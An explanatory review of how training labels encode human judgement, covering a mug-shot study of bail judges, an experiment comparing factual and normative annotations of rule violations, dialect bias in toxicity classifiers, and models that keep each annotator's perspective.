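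Ludwig and Mullainathan also tested whether what people already knew could explain the network's predictions. They paid online workers to rate the photographs for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists had linked to people's reactions to faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Other workers saw pairs of real mug shots and guessed which defendant the judge had jailed. They were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Together with sex, age and race, these ratings and guesses explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions, and sex alone explained 19.5%.

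The unexplained remainder could have been noise, so the more telling test used the judges' actual decisions. The network's predictions explained 3.3% of the variance in those decisions, while all the known features together explained 1.6%. Controlling for the known features weakened the link between predictions and decisions only slightly, so something else about the photographs was helping to predict detention.

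### Morphing

Hoffman could read a judge's weights from the regression, but a network of this kind has tens of millions of weights, and learning that one of them concerns a particular pixel is not useful. A common remedy is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a network trained to predict age, and it highlighted nearly the whole face. Even a map that highlighted only the chin would not show whether the prediction depends on the chin's width or on how well it is shaved.

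Their alternative was to alter the face and see what changed, which they call morphing. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 33,100 mug shots, because adjusting the pixels directly changes the prediction but leaves an image that no longer looks like a face. In a GAN, one network generates images while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and training them against each other improves both. The generator turns a list of 512 numbers, z, into a realistic mug shot of a person who does not exist. Similar lists produce similar faces.

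Morphing changes the list instead of the pixels. Starting from a random face, the program repeats this step:

new z = old z + 0.1 × (gradient of predicted detention)

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to z raises the prediction fastest. The program adds the gradient to z until the prediction reaches 35%. Subtracting it instead produces a second version of the same face, with a prediction of 10% or less. The two versions should differ mainly in features that affect the prediction, whereas two real mug shots with such different predictions would also differ in many ways unrelated to detention.

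Fifty-four online workers then tried to put the difference into words. Each first saw 50 morphed pairs and guessed which face had the higher risk of detention, with feedback after every guess and a small payment for right answers. Their accuracy began close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. Three research assistants with no other part in the project sorted the workers' descriptions of what they had seen into groups. Nearly 40% of the workers had mentioned how well-groomed the person was, typically using words such as "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy".

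To check this, another 343 workers rated almost 33,000 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. The network did predict less detention for people rated as better groomed. Its predicted detention risk was 1.7 percentage points lower when grooming was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher.

The next round had to hold grooming fixed, or workers would have named it again. Ludwig and Mullainathan retrained the detention network on pairs of one detained and one released defendant with the same grooming score and skin tone. Grooming no longer helped to tell detained from released, so the new network had to rely on other features. The more obvious method was to train a model to predict grooming and steer the morphs away from any change in its output, but over hundreds of small steps that model's mistakes would have let the morphs change grooming again. Of 52 new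 workers who saw the new morphs, about 22% described a wider, rounder or heavier face, and ratings of real photographs again matched the network's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan stopped after this round, although the procedure could have continued.

The researchers had first tested the method on age, a feature they already knew. Shown faces morphed by predicted age, workers picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. So the method can recover an obvious feature, but grooming and heaviness were evidently much harder to see.

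### Why the researchers did not interpret the faces themselves

If Ludwig and Mullainathan had interpreted the morphs themselves, they would not have known whether their ideas came from the images or from what they already believed. They call this the "Rorschach test problem", after the inkblots in which people see whatever is on their minds. Both are economists who have read a great deal about courts, and they could come up with a plausible theory about almost any pair of faces. A feature is more likely to be in the images if many strangers independently name it.

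Workers could agree just because they share a stereotype of what a criminal looks like, so the ratings of real photographs are a stronger check. If the first workers had only imagined a difference in grooming, we would not expect other people's ratings of grooming to correlate with the network's predictions.

These ratings can be used to check that a name is roughly right, but not that it is the best one, because any feature that tends to accompany good grooming, such as looking prosperous or rested, would also correlate with the predictions. "Well-groomed" is itself a subjective label, and an unusually unreliable one, since two workers' ratings of the same photograph correlated at just 0.14. Averaging about 11 ratings per photograph in the test cases reduced the noise, but the remaining noise probably makes the effect of grooming look smaller than it is.

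The method also misses any feature that the image generator can't render or that people have no words for. Grooming, heaviness and all the previously known features together explain 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. Some of the rest is presumably noise, but much of the network's criterion may still be unnamed.

### Well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants

Judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well-groomed, and also more likely to release those with heavier faces. These are the differences in detention rates, in percentage points:

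| Groups compared | Difference in detention rate |
|---|---|
| Highest and lowest quarter of photograph-based predictions | 20.4 |
| Men and women | 10.2 |
| Least and most heavy-faced quarter | 7.0 |
| Least and most well-groomed quarter | 5.5 |
| Violent and nonviolent arrests | 4.8 |
| Darkest and lightest quarter of skin tone | 4.3 |

The result for heavy faces hardly changes after adjusting for sex, age, race, skin tone, the four psychological traits and people's guesses. The same adjustment roughly halves the effect of grooming and leaves it on the edge of statistical significance, perhaps because raters see tidy people as more competent.

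People often have limited insight into their own criteria, so those who work in the courts may have missed these features. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff of a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide. The staff mentioned criminal records, judges' misunderstandings of the law and the social background to offending, but the only aspect of appearance they mentioned was race. After looking at pairs of mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

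Yet their guesses about whom the judge had jailed were about as accurate as the network's on the same 360 comparisons. The two sets of predictions overlapped so little that combining them explained about twice as much as either alone. If that holds beyond this small sample, experienced people can see things in a mug shot that the network missed. The network's criterion would then be an incomplete account of the judges' criterion, even where it is accurate.

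### Do judges react to grooming and heavy faces?

All of these results are correlations. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that proving a causal effect on judges is beyond the scope of their article, and they present the two features as hypotheses worth testing.

Grooming might stand in for something else, such as drug use, mental illness or poverty, so the researchers adjusted for drug arrests and had workers rate the photographs for signs of mental illness and for socioeconomic status. They also tested whether "heavy-faced" was another name for "baby-faced", a feature that earlier mock trials had linked to verdicts. Grooming and heavy-facedness both still predicted detention after these adjustments.

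The check on poverty is the least convincing. A stranger's guess at a defendant's status from a mug shot is a poor measure of how much money the defendant has, and that can affect the label directly. Suppose a judge sets the same bail for two defendants, and the better-groomed one pays within three days while the other can't. The data would show that the less well-groomed defendant was detained, even if the judge had paid no attention to either face. How much of the grooming effect arises in this way is unknown.

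Well-groomed people may act more confidently in court or explain themselves better to their lawyers, and the judge may react to that instead of their appearance, so Ludwig and Mullainathan also ran an experiment without a courtroom. They asked 500 online participants to play the judge and choose which of two invented defendants to detain, given each one's charge, record and face. The program picked one of the two faces at random and morphed it to look better groomed. Another 500 people made the same kind of choice, but with one face morphed to look heavier.

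According to the article, participants detained less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants more often. The effects were small, at 1.3 percentage points for grooming, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and 1.9 points for heaviness. Although the two faces in a pair were close to opposite extremes, the morphing had only about as much effect as moving a defendant 4 to 6 places up a 100-place ranking by risk of rearrest. An appendix to the working paper reverses the direction of both effects, which contradicts the main text of both versions and is probably a mistake.

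So faces can sway laypeople a little when they can see nothing of the defendant's behaviour. It is still unknown whether faces sway judges, and the morphs inevitably changed other aspects of the face too. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest field experiments, such as helping some defendants tidy up before a hearing or varying the screen size when defendants appear by video.

### Later work on judges and altered images

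*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), by other researchers, presents the study's method as one of several ways to learn what a predictive model gets right that existing theories miss. A simpler way is to collect the cases that the model predicts correctly and the theory does not, and look for what they have in common. But this depends on researchers noticing the patterns themselves, which Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted to avoid.

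Altered images are also useful to researchers who already know which feature they want to study. *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025), which cites the mug shot study among several that use generative models to alter images, changes one aspect of a picture and keeps the rest constant. Its altered pictures include photographs of Donald Trump. Researchers who start with a known feature skip the hardest part of the mug shot study, which was finding a feature that nobody had thought of.

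In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each magistrate judge and found that small, readable formulas could generally capture the decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan had trained one network on a whole county's decisions, which combines the preferences of many judges. If some judges care about grooming and others about the shape of a face, the network will show a moderate preference for both that no actual judge holds. A majority vote among annotators can likewise produce a rule that none of them follows. A readable formula, however, can include only the features its makers thought to measure, so one built from court records could fit a judge well and still miss an effect of the defendant's face.

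### What a system trained on these decisions would inherit

If the county had built a system to imitate its judges and given it the mug shots, the system would have recommended jail more often for people with untidy hair or thin faces, although the law mentions neither. As with the toxicity filters, a test on held-out cases would not have revealed the problem, because the same judges decided those cases.

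Like Goldberg's equations, the system would probably have applied the judges' preferences more consistently than the judges did. Consistency helps when the preferences are sound, but here it would have made a tendency that the courts followed only loosely into a regular policy.

Leaving out the photographs would prevent the system from reacting to faces directly, but the labels would still have other problems. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite research showing that judges misjudge risk partly by giving too much weight to the current charge, and a system trained to imitate judges would learn to do the same. If poorer defendants stay in jail because they can't pay bail, the labels also mark them as people to detain, and the system would learn to treat anything in the court records that correlates with poverty as a reason for detention.

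The alternative is to train a model on outcomes instead of judgements. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes a 2018 study that used 758,027 New York City cases to predict missed court dates and rearrests. The study found that, compared with judges' decisions, decisions based on such predictions could in principle reduce both crime and the number of people in jail. But outcome data also depend partly on human judgement. Police decide whom to arrest, perhaps partly by appearance, and rearrests are known only for defendants judges released.

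## Dress codes and other rules when annotators are asked for facts or for verdicts

The bail judges' decisions followed aspects of defendants' appearance that the law does not mention. To keep such influences out of the labels, a developer could ask annotators only for facts, such as whether a skirt is short, and have a program apply the dress code. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same labels as asking people directly whether an outfit breaks the dress code. The fact-based method produced more violations than direct judgments did under all four rules they tested. The written criterion was the same for both methods, so the difference came from how people applied it.

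### Four invented rules

Balagopalan and colleagues modelled their rules on real dress codes, school meal policies, building pet policies and forum guidelines. An item breaks a rule if it has any one of three features:

| Setting | Features that break the rule |
|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
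| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or other sensitive characteristics; threats; obscene language |

None of the features depends on anyone's intentions or calls for specialist knowledge, but several are matters of degree, such as whether a dog is large. For each rule, the team picked 2,000 photographs or comments that arguably had at least one of the features. The comments came from the Civil Comments archive.

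Some crowdworkers answered yes or no for each feature, without seeing the rule. If a person said yes to any feature, the researchers inferred a violation from that person's answers. Other crowdworkers read the rule, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition. Balagopalan and colleagues call the inferred labels "descriptive" and the verdicts "normative".

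Suppose a photograph shows a shaggy, fairly large dog with its mouth open (the numbers here are invented). Of the 20 people asked for facts, 8 call the dog large, 6 call it badly groomed and 3 say it looks aggressive. Three people tick two features each, so 14 people tick at least one, and the inferred label is 14/20 = 0.70. Of the 20 people asked for a verdict, 7 say the dog breaks the pet code, which gives 0.35. With a cut-off of 0.5, the photograph counts as a violation in the training set built from facts and as acceptable in the one built from verdicts. The inferred label reaches a majority even though none of the three features does, because ticking any one of them counts as a violation.

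### How far the labels differed

For meals and dogs, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was on average 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the inferred labels than in the verdicts. For clothing and comments it was less than 8 points higher.

The mean absolute difference, which ignores direction, ranged from about 10 points for clothing and comments to 20 for meals and dogs. This measure exaggerates the effect, because two groups of 20 people would differ somewhat even if they answered the same question. Chance produces an average gap of about 13 points on an item that splits people evenly, and about 8 points on one that only a tenth of people would flag. The 10-point figure could therefore be mostly chance. The averages that account for direction are more trustworthy, because chance gaps in opposite directions tend to cancel out over 2,000 items.

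The team also tested each item separately. The share with significantly different labels ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals, and reached 63% for contested meal photographs, those where at least a fifth of the inferred labels disagreed with the rest. With only 20 people a side, the test misses many real differences. The invented dog's gap of seven votes is about the smallest that would be significant for an item in the middle of the range. But up to 5% of items can show a significant difference by chance, so the 3.5% for comments is no evidence that the question changed the label of any particular comment.

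All these figures depend on which items the researchers chose. They looked for photographs and comments that might have a forbidden feature. An ordinary sample of school lunches would probably contain more clear cases and show a smaller gap.

### Context without the rule

A skirt that is short for the office may not be short for a night out. People who had read the dress code knew the setting, and that alone might have changed their answers, although it would probably have made them stricter about skirts, not more lenient.

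Balagopalan and colleagues therefore asked a third set of people for facts and told them the context but not the rule. They learned, for example, that the question was whether clothes could be worn in an office or school, or whether a dog would be out of place in a small indoor space. Their inferred labels still differed from the verdicts on average. For meals and dogs, the context made no significant difference to the inferred labels. For comments, it raised the share of items whose labels differed significantly from the verdicts, from about 4% to 10%.

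So knowing the context can't be the whole explanation. But people who had only the context didn't know the rule, or that a yes would count against anything, so the control can't show whether reading the rule or passing judgement made the difference.

Verdicts also stayed much the same when the researchers asked whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it violated it, and when they asked about the features before the verdict instead of after. Question order had mattered in a 1970 study by Simon and Mahan, which Balagopalan and colleagues cite. Jurors in that study were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act.

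The team filled the conditions by releasing batches of work one after another, as is common on crowdsourcing sites, instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the question they were asked. The gap remained, though, after the team adjusted for demographic differences.

### What the models learned

The team then trained standard models, ResNet-50 for images and ALBERT for text, on each kind of label and tested them against verdicts on held-out items. The models trained on inferred labels were less accurate in every setting and wrongly flagged more items. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when the team added 20% to 40% label noise or removed 50% to 95% of the data. On comments, switching ALBERT from inferred labels to verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the inferred labels and switching to the larger model BERT improved accuracy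 by 2.1%. The comment results varied considerably between training runs, so the rough comparison matters more than the exact figures.

The models trained on verdicts predictably did better, because verdicts counted as the right answers. If inferred labels had counted as right, the result would presumably have reversed. The size of the gap is more informative, because developers devote far more effort to model size and data volume than to the wording of a question.

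Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that developers routinely train rule-enforcing systems on factual labels, but the researchers could name only a few examples because companies disclose so little. One is Perspective API, Jigsaw's service for scoring toxicity. Jigsaw's annotators said whether a comment was toxic, which is a different question from whether a site should remove it.

### Can a verdict be split into facts and a rule?

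Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that judging violations is a holistic process that "cannot be neatly decomposed" into finding facts and applying a rule. Their results support the narrower claim that the answers people give without knowing the rule are a poor substitute for verdicts. People who knew the rule may still have checked the three features one by one, but applied a stricter standard to each.

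The features they marked fit this reading. For 11 of the 12 features, people who knew the rule were less likely to mark the feature as present than people who didn't. But they marked the features on the same screen where they gave their verdict, and someone who has just decided that a dog doesn't break the rule may be reluctant to mark it as large.

The explanation that the team itself offers also implies a higher bar. A wrong description harms nobody, but a wrong verdict might harm a person, so people give the benefit of the doubt. In decision theory, someone who weighs the two possible errors should flag a violation only if

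probability that the feature is present > cost of a wrongful flag / (cost of a wrongful flag + cost of a missed violation)

If a wrongful flag is as bad as a miss, an annotator should flag an item when they are more than 50% sure that it breaks the rule. If a wrongful flag is twice as bad, the threshold rises to 67%. An annotator who is 60% sure that a dog counts as large will then call it large when asked for facts but won't flag it when asked for a verdict. This annotator would still be applying a rule to facts, but with a higher burden of proof, and a developer could imitate that by raising the cut-off for inferred labels. If one higher cut-off reproduced the verdicts item by item, that would be strong evidence against the holistic account. In *Study*, an article for MIT News, Zewe quotes Balagopalan as saying that the team did not explicitly test why the gap arises.

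Better evidence against a simple split comes from cases where nobody doubts the facts. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) gave 115 people short stories about rules. In one, a restaurant banned dogs to stop noisy interruptions by unruly pets. A well-behaved service dog breaks the wording of that rule but not its purpose, while a squawking parrot does the reverse. Both the wording and the purpose affected whether people agreed that someone "broke the rule".

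A rule's purpose might explain part of the gap in the pet setting too. An annotator could let a big, placid dog through because the code is meant to keep out dogs that don't suit apartments. The context control does not rule this out, because people in that condition knew roughly what the code was for but could only mark on the form whether the dog was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

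### Are people too lenient?

It is also possible that the inferred labels are better, because the program applies the rule as written while people let violations go. Turri and Blouw, in *Excuse Validation*, found that people sometimes let clear violations go. In one of their stories, Doreen drives at 60 miles per hour where the limit is 55, because a faulty speedometer shows 55. Only 45% of readers agreed that driving at that speed was in any sense incorrect, although all of them had correctly stated her speed and the limit. Across all five stories, the figure was about half. In a second experiment, 56% said yes when asked plainly whether the person broke the rules.

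When a chess player overran a time limit and the story gave no detailed excuse, 93 of 95 people said that he had broken the rules. Later experiments let people answer that someone had "unintentionally" broken the rules, and almost everyone chose that answer. When the only choices were yes and no, many people had apparently used "no" to mean that the driver was not to blame.

This kind of leniency doesn't fit the four invented rules well, because there is no excuse to consider when judging a plate of fried food. But the wording of those items is vague. People can give the benefit of the doubt only when they are unsure, and "large" leaves room for doubt, whereas a thirty-second limit on a chess move is definite.

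The inferred labels are not clearly more consistent either. The program applies the if-then step the same way every time, but it works from people's opinions about size and grooming, and those people often disagreed. Whether the verdicts are too lenient depends on what the landlord meant by the rule. If the landlord wants every doubtful dog kept out, the inferred labels are the better choice, but the verdicts are better if the landlord wrote "large" expecting a caretaker to use some judgement.

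### Experts and language models as annotators

All the annotators were crowdworkers in the United States and Canada. Zewe reports that the team wanted to repeat the study with experts such as doctors or lawyers, but no such direct replication seems to have appeared.

The nearest evidence on experts suggests they may stray further from the written rule than novices. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, while GPT-4o and a group of students responded to precedent but not sympathy. The experiment did not compare factual questions with verdicts, so it can't show whether the gap between the two would be wider among experts.

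Language models can show a gap in the opposite direction. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, showed 928 home surveillance videos to three models of the time. They asked whether a crime was happening, and separately whether the police should be called:

| Model | Yes, a crime is happening | Yes, call the police |
|---|---|---|
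| GPT-4 (excluding refusals) | 0.5% | 20% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | about 45% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | about 45% |

Human annotators had seen a theft or break-in in 39% of the videos. This comparison is looser than the one with dress codes, because it can be sensible to call the police about something that may turn out not to be a crime. The explanation based on the harm of different mistakes could also apply here, since ignoring a burglary is worse than an unnecessary call, which should lower the threshold for calling. But that explanation can fit a gap in either direction, so it is weak until somebody measures those harms separately.

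A language model asked for verdicts may not read the rule literally. Nunes and colleagues ran their experiments on 13 models, whose verdicts depended on both the rule's wording and its purpose, much as people's did. This held in new stories that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended.

Models can also be stricter than people when both answer the same question. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two language models judged whether pieces of advice fitted a documented cultural norm. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the "aligned" labels but only about 86% of all labels, so the models mostly erred by failing advice that people would have passed. The comparison used just 105 human annotations.

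### Choosing the question

Smaller changes than the one from facts to verdicts can shift the annotators' criterion. When Kern and colleagues randomly assigned people to five versions of a form for marking hate speech and offensive language, the share of posts that people marked differed considerably between versions. (Whether instructions ask for people's own idea of hate speech or for a company's is a separate choice, and both are factual questions in the sense used here.)

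Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that dataset makers publish the exact question they asked annotators, and that anyone who uses a model to enforce a rule first test it on annotators' verdicts about that rule. The test set can be much smaller than the training data, and it would show whether the model is too strict before anyone uses it to enforce the rule.

Some newer datasets collect facts and judgements from the same people. The annotators for *NoRA* (2026), which concerns what a person wearing a camera should do next, first listed 5 to 10 facts about each scene. The instructions were to describe what they saw, where possible, rather than use words such as "rude". They then linked the facts to reasons for acting, such as safety or politeness. Although the two steps are formally separate, the annotators know what the facts are for, and the experiments with the four rules suggest that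 this knowledge can change which facts people report.

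## Toxic comments and whose standard a classifier learns

Unlike a dress code, the label "offensive" doesn't specify which features count as a violation, so an annotator's own standard and knowledge of the writer matter more. In 2019, researchers found that classifiers trained on crowdworkers' labels had learned to treat a dialect as a sign of offensiveness.

African American English (AAE) is a group of dialects common among, but not limited to, Black Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested Jigsaw's Perspective API on pairs of equivalent sentences. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although AAE speakers understand the second sentence as harmless.

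### Dialect in the labels and in the classifiers

Twitter accounts typically don't state a person's race, so Sap and colleagues used dialect as a stand-in. They estimated dialect from vocabulary, using a model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets with known locations and census figures on race. Roughly, a word counts towards African American English (AAE) if it is common in tweets from areas where many Black people live.

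Sap and colleagues applied this model to two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. The first held about 25,000 tweets marked "hate speech", "offensive" or neither, and the second about 100,000 marked "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or none of these. A tweet's estimated probability of being in AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

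These correlations do not prove that the annotators misjudged anything. The first collection began with a search for 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech vocabulary. If those terms included words that Black speakers have reclaimed, the search would have gathered an unusually coarse sample of AAE.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on held-out tweets in AAE and in "white-aligned" English:

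| | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| First collection: wrongly marked "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second collection: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Second collection: wrongly marked "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was more accurate on AAE than on white-aligned English, yet it marked as offensive nearly half of the AAE tweets that annotators had labeled inoffensive. This can happen if annotators labeled almost all the AAE tweets offensive. A classifier that marks every tweet offensive would then score well, and its only errors would be on the few tweets labeled inoffensive. The table counts errors against the annotators' labels, so these errors are in addition to any bias in the labels.

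The two classifiers showed the same tendency on tweets from other sources. In a collection of 56 million tweets, they marked AAE tweets as "offensive" or "abusive" at more than twice the rate of white-aligned tweets. In another, where 4,132 people had reported their own race, they marked tweets by Black authors as "offensive" 1.5 times as often. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison assumes that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average.

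The pattern extended beyond two collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested classifiers trained on five sets of labelled tweets. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), all five predicted abuse substantially more often in AAE than in standard American English.

### Telling annotators about the dialect

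To find out whether the annotators' ignorance of dialect was part of the cause, Sap and colleagues had new crowdworkers label 1,351 of the tweets. One group saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was asked to think about the author's likely race directly. These are the shares who answered "yes" for AAE tweets:

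| | Text only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to you | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only the information about race reliably affected ratings of personal offence.

Every group labelled the same tweets, so how researchers collected them cannot explain these differences. The extra information changed the annotators' criterion, or at least their answers. Sap and colleagues mention as a limitation that some annotators may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three quarters of the annotators were white, so the experiment is weak evidence of how AAE speakers would have labelled the tweets.

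### Annotators' beliefs

Two years later, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked in *Annotators with Attitudes* whether people's beliefs predict their labels. In the first of two studies, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in AAE and five contained swear words. Participants also answered questionnaires on seven attitudes, including traditionalism, support for unrestricted speech and "racist beliefs", meaning denial of racial inequality or resentment of minorities.

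Participants who scored higher on racist beliefs tended to rate the prejudiced posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so these scores accounted for about a third of the variation between participants. Those who thought hate speech does serious harm tended to rate the same posts as more racist, with a correlation of 0.53.

The results for AAE were much weaker. Racist beliefs correlated only 0.09 with ratings of racism, explaining less than 1% of the variation, and no attitude reliably predicted how offensive people found the AAE posts. Black and white participants did not differ reliably either.

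The second study was closer to ordinary dataset work, with 173 people rating 571 posts and six ratings for each post. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Raters' racist beliefs had a borderline association with their ratings of offensiveness and none with their ratings of racism. Some of these AAE posts contained swear words or slurs, so the ratings may partly reflect attitudes to vulgarity. According to the paper's summary, people with high scores for racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. This describes the direction of the effect fairly but could mislead a reader about its size.

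Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with the ratings. For prejudiced posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers describe this comparison as a pilot.

Both studies are now historical evidence, because the 2019 classifiers were small networks built on ready-made word vectors, whereas newer moderation models can take in whole sentences and, in some cases, a written policy. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, published in October 2026, still relies on these studies when it argues that automated moderation penalises dialect. They explain how such a bias can get from labels into a model, but they don't measure how strong it is in the models platforms use today.

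### Tightening the instructions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, trace much of the trouble to datasets whose makers never decided what the labels were for. Under their prescriptive paradigm, annotators apply one belief, which the guidelines spell out. Under the descriptive paradigm, annotators give their own views, and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. (Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for labels inferred from factual questions.)

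As with Coyne's three roles for annotators, the right choice depends on what the labels are for. Röttger and colleagues object only to datasets that follow neither paradigm properly, because these capture neither an interpretable range of views nor a consistent policy.

They tested the contrast by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups. All labelled the same 200 tweets, which came from the first of the collections that Sap and colleagues had examined in 2019:

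| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The second and third groups answered the same question, so the detailed guidelines must have produced the agreement. Asking about "criteria" and adding a short definition made no difference, and people seem to have relied on their own opinions instead.

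Supporters of the prescriptive approach treat disagreement as "a call to action", because either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. Another advantage is that outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them, which they can't do with a standard that exists only in annotators' heads. But guidelines never cover everything. Facebook's ran to 300 pages by 2021, and even legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

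Annotators can also agree closely on a bad standard. If guidelines told them to mark every slur as hateful, they would agree in marking reclaimed slurs as hateful, and a classifier would learn to flag them. Better guidelines could tell annotators to consider dialect, much as the 2019 experiment did. Röttger and colleagues conclude from that experiment that such prompts reduce but do not eliminate racial bias.

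### A separate prediction for each annotator

Perspectivists hold that a subjective question can have several valid answers, so datasets should keep each annotator's labels even when they disagree. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, describes a weak and a strong version. Weak perspectivism allows for differences between annotators, for example by giving some annotators more weight, but still produces one label. Strong perspectivism keeps the whole range of answers as the prediction target.

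Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, add a practical argument against majority voting. Usually only a few annotators see each post, so different people may judge two posts that contain the same phrase. If most of one group find the phrase offensive and most of the other group do not, majority voting gives it opposite labels. Each annotator may have been consistent, but the model is trained on combined labels that look like noise.

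Their solution is a model with a shared part and a small separate part, called a head, for each annotator. They trained it on the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 annotators labelled 27,665 posts, with about three labels per post. It works as follows:

1. BERT, the shared part, turns a post into a list of 768 numbers that represent its content.
2. Each of the 18 heads multiplies these numbers by its own weights and converts the result into a probability that its annotator would label the post "hate".
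3. During training, the program compares predictions with labels only for the annotators who labelled that post. If annotators 2, 5 and 11 did so, only their three heads change.
4. The same corrections also adjust BERT. All 18 heads therefore benefit from every post, including heads for annotators who never saw it.
5. For a new post, all 18 heads make a prediction. The developer can take a majority vote, report the split or consult only some of the heads.

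In symbols, with h(x) for the list of numbers that represents post x:

prediction for annotator j = softmax(Wⱼ × h(x) + bⱼ)

Softmax is a function that turns scores into probabilities. The weights Wⱼ and bⱼ belong to annotator j alone, while every annotator shares h(x).

Davani and colleagues compared this model with an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flags). On predicting the majority label, the ordinary classifier scored 57.3 and the model with 18 heads scored 59.5. The model with 18 heads had higher precision (59% versus 50%) but lower recall (60% versus 69%), so it raised fewer false alarms but missed more hate speech. One post it missed was "It's OK to be a Nazi!!", which only 44% of the heads labelled as hate, although every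 annotator who saw it had done so.

The heads were more useful for identifying doubtful cases. Davani and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty as the number of heads voting "hate" times the number voting "not hate", divided by the square of the total. A 17 to 1 split gives 0.05, and a 10 to 8 split gives 0.25. Uncertainty averaged 0.05 when the model matched the majority label and 0.17 when it did not, so a platform could send posts with close votes to a human moderator.

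The design works less well when each annotator has labelled few examples. On GoEmotions, which had 82 annotators, it outperformed the ordinary classifier on only two of six emotions. Some annotators had never used a given emotion label in the training data, so the model's heads for those annotators had no positive examples of it. When Davani and colleagues dropped annotators with 1,000 labels or fewer, the model did better than the ordinary classifier on four emotions, but the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

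### Grouping annotators by agreement

Belay and colleagues address this shortage by pooling annotators who label alike. Their reasoning is that two people who independently give the same labels probably share a perspective. The method needs only anonymous annotator numbers:

1. For each pair of annotators, calculate kappa on the items that both labelled.
2. Treat 1 minus kappa as the distance between them.
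3. Use a standard clustering program to put annotators who are close together into the same group.
4. Take a majority vote within each group, and train one head per group instead of one per annotator.

In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, for example, one of the 11 annotators supplied 46% of the labels and another only 4%. The program sorted the 11 into three groups and trained a head on each group's combined labels, including those from the less active annotators.

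Some of the very large gains reported over majority voting probably result from a failed comparison model. On the Gab Hate Corpus, Belay and colleagues report scores of 47.4 for majority voting and 73.6 for grouped annotators, each the average of the F1 scores for "hate" and "not hate". Because about 91% of the posts are not hate, a model that never flagged anything would score about 95 on "not hate" and 0 on "hate", for an average of 47.5. The majority-vote model apparently learned to do this. The same calculation reproduces its score of 26.5 on Mozambican Portuguese.

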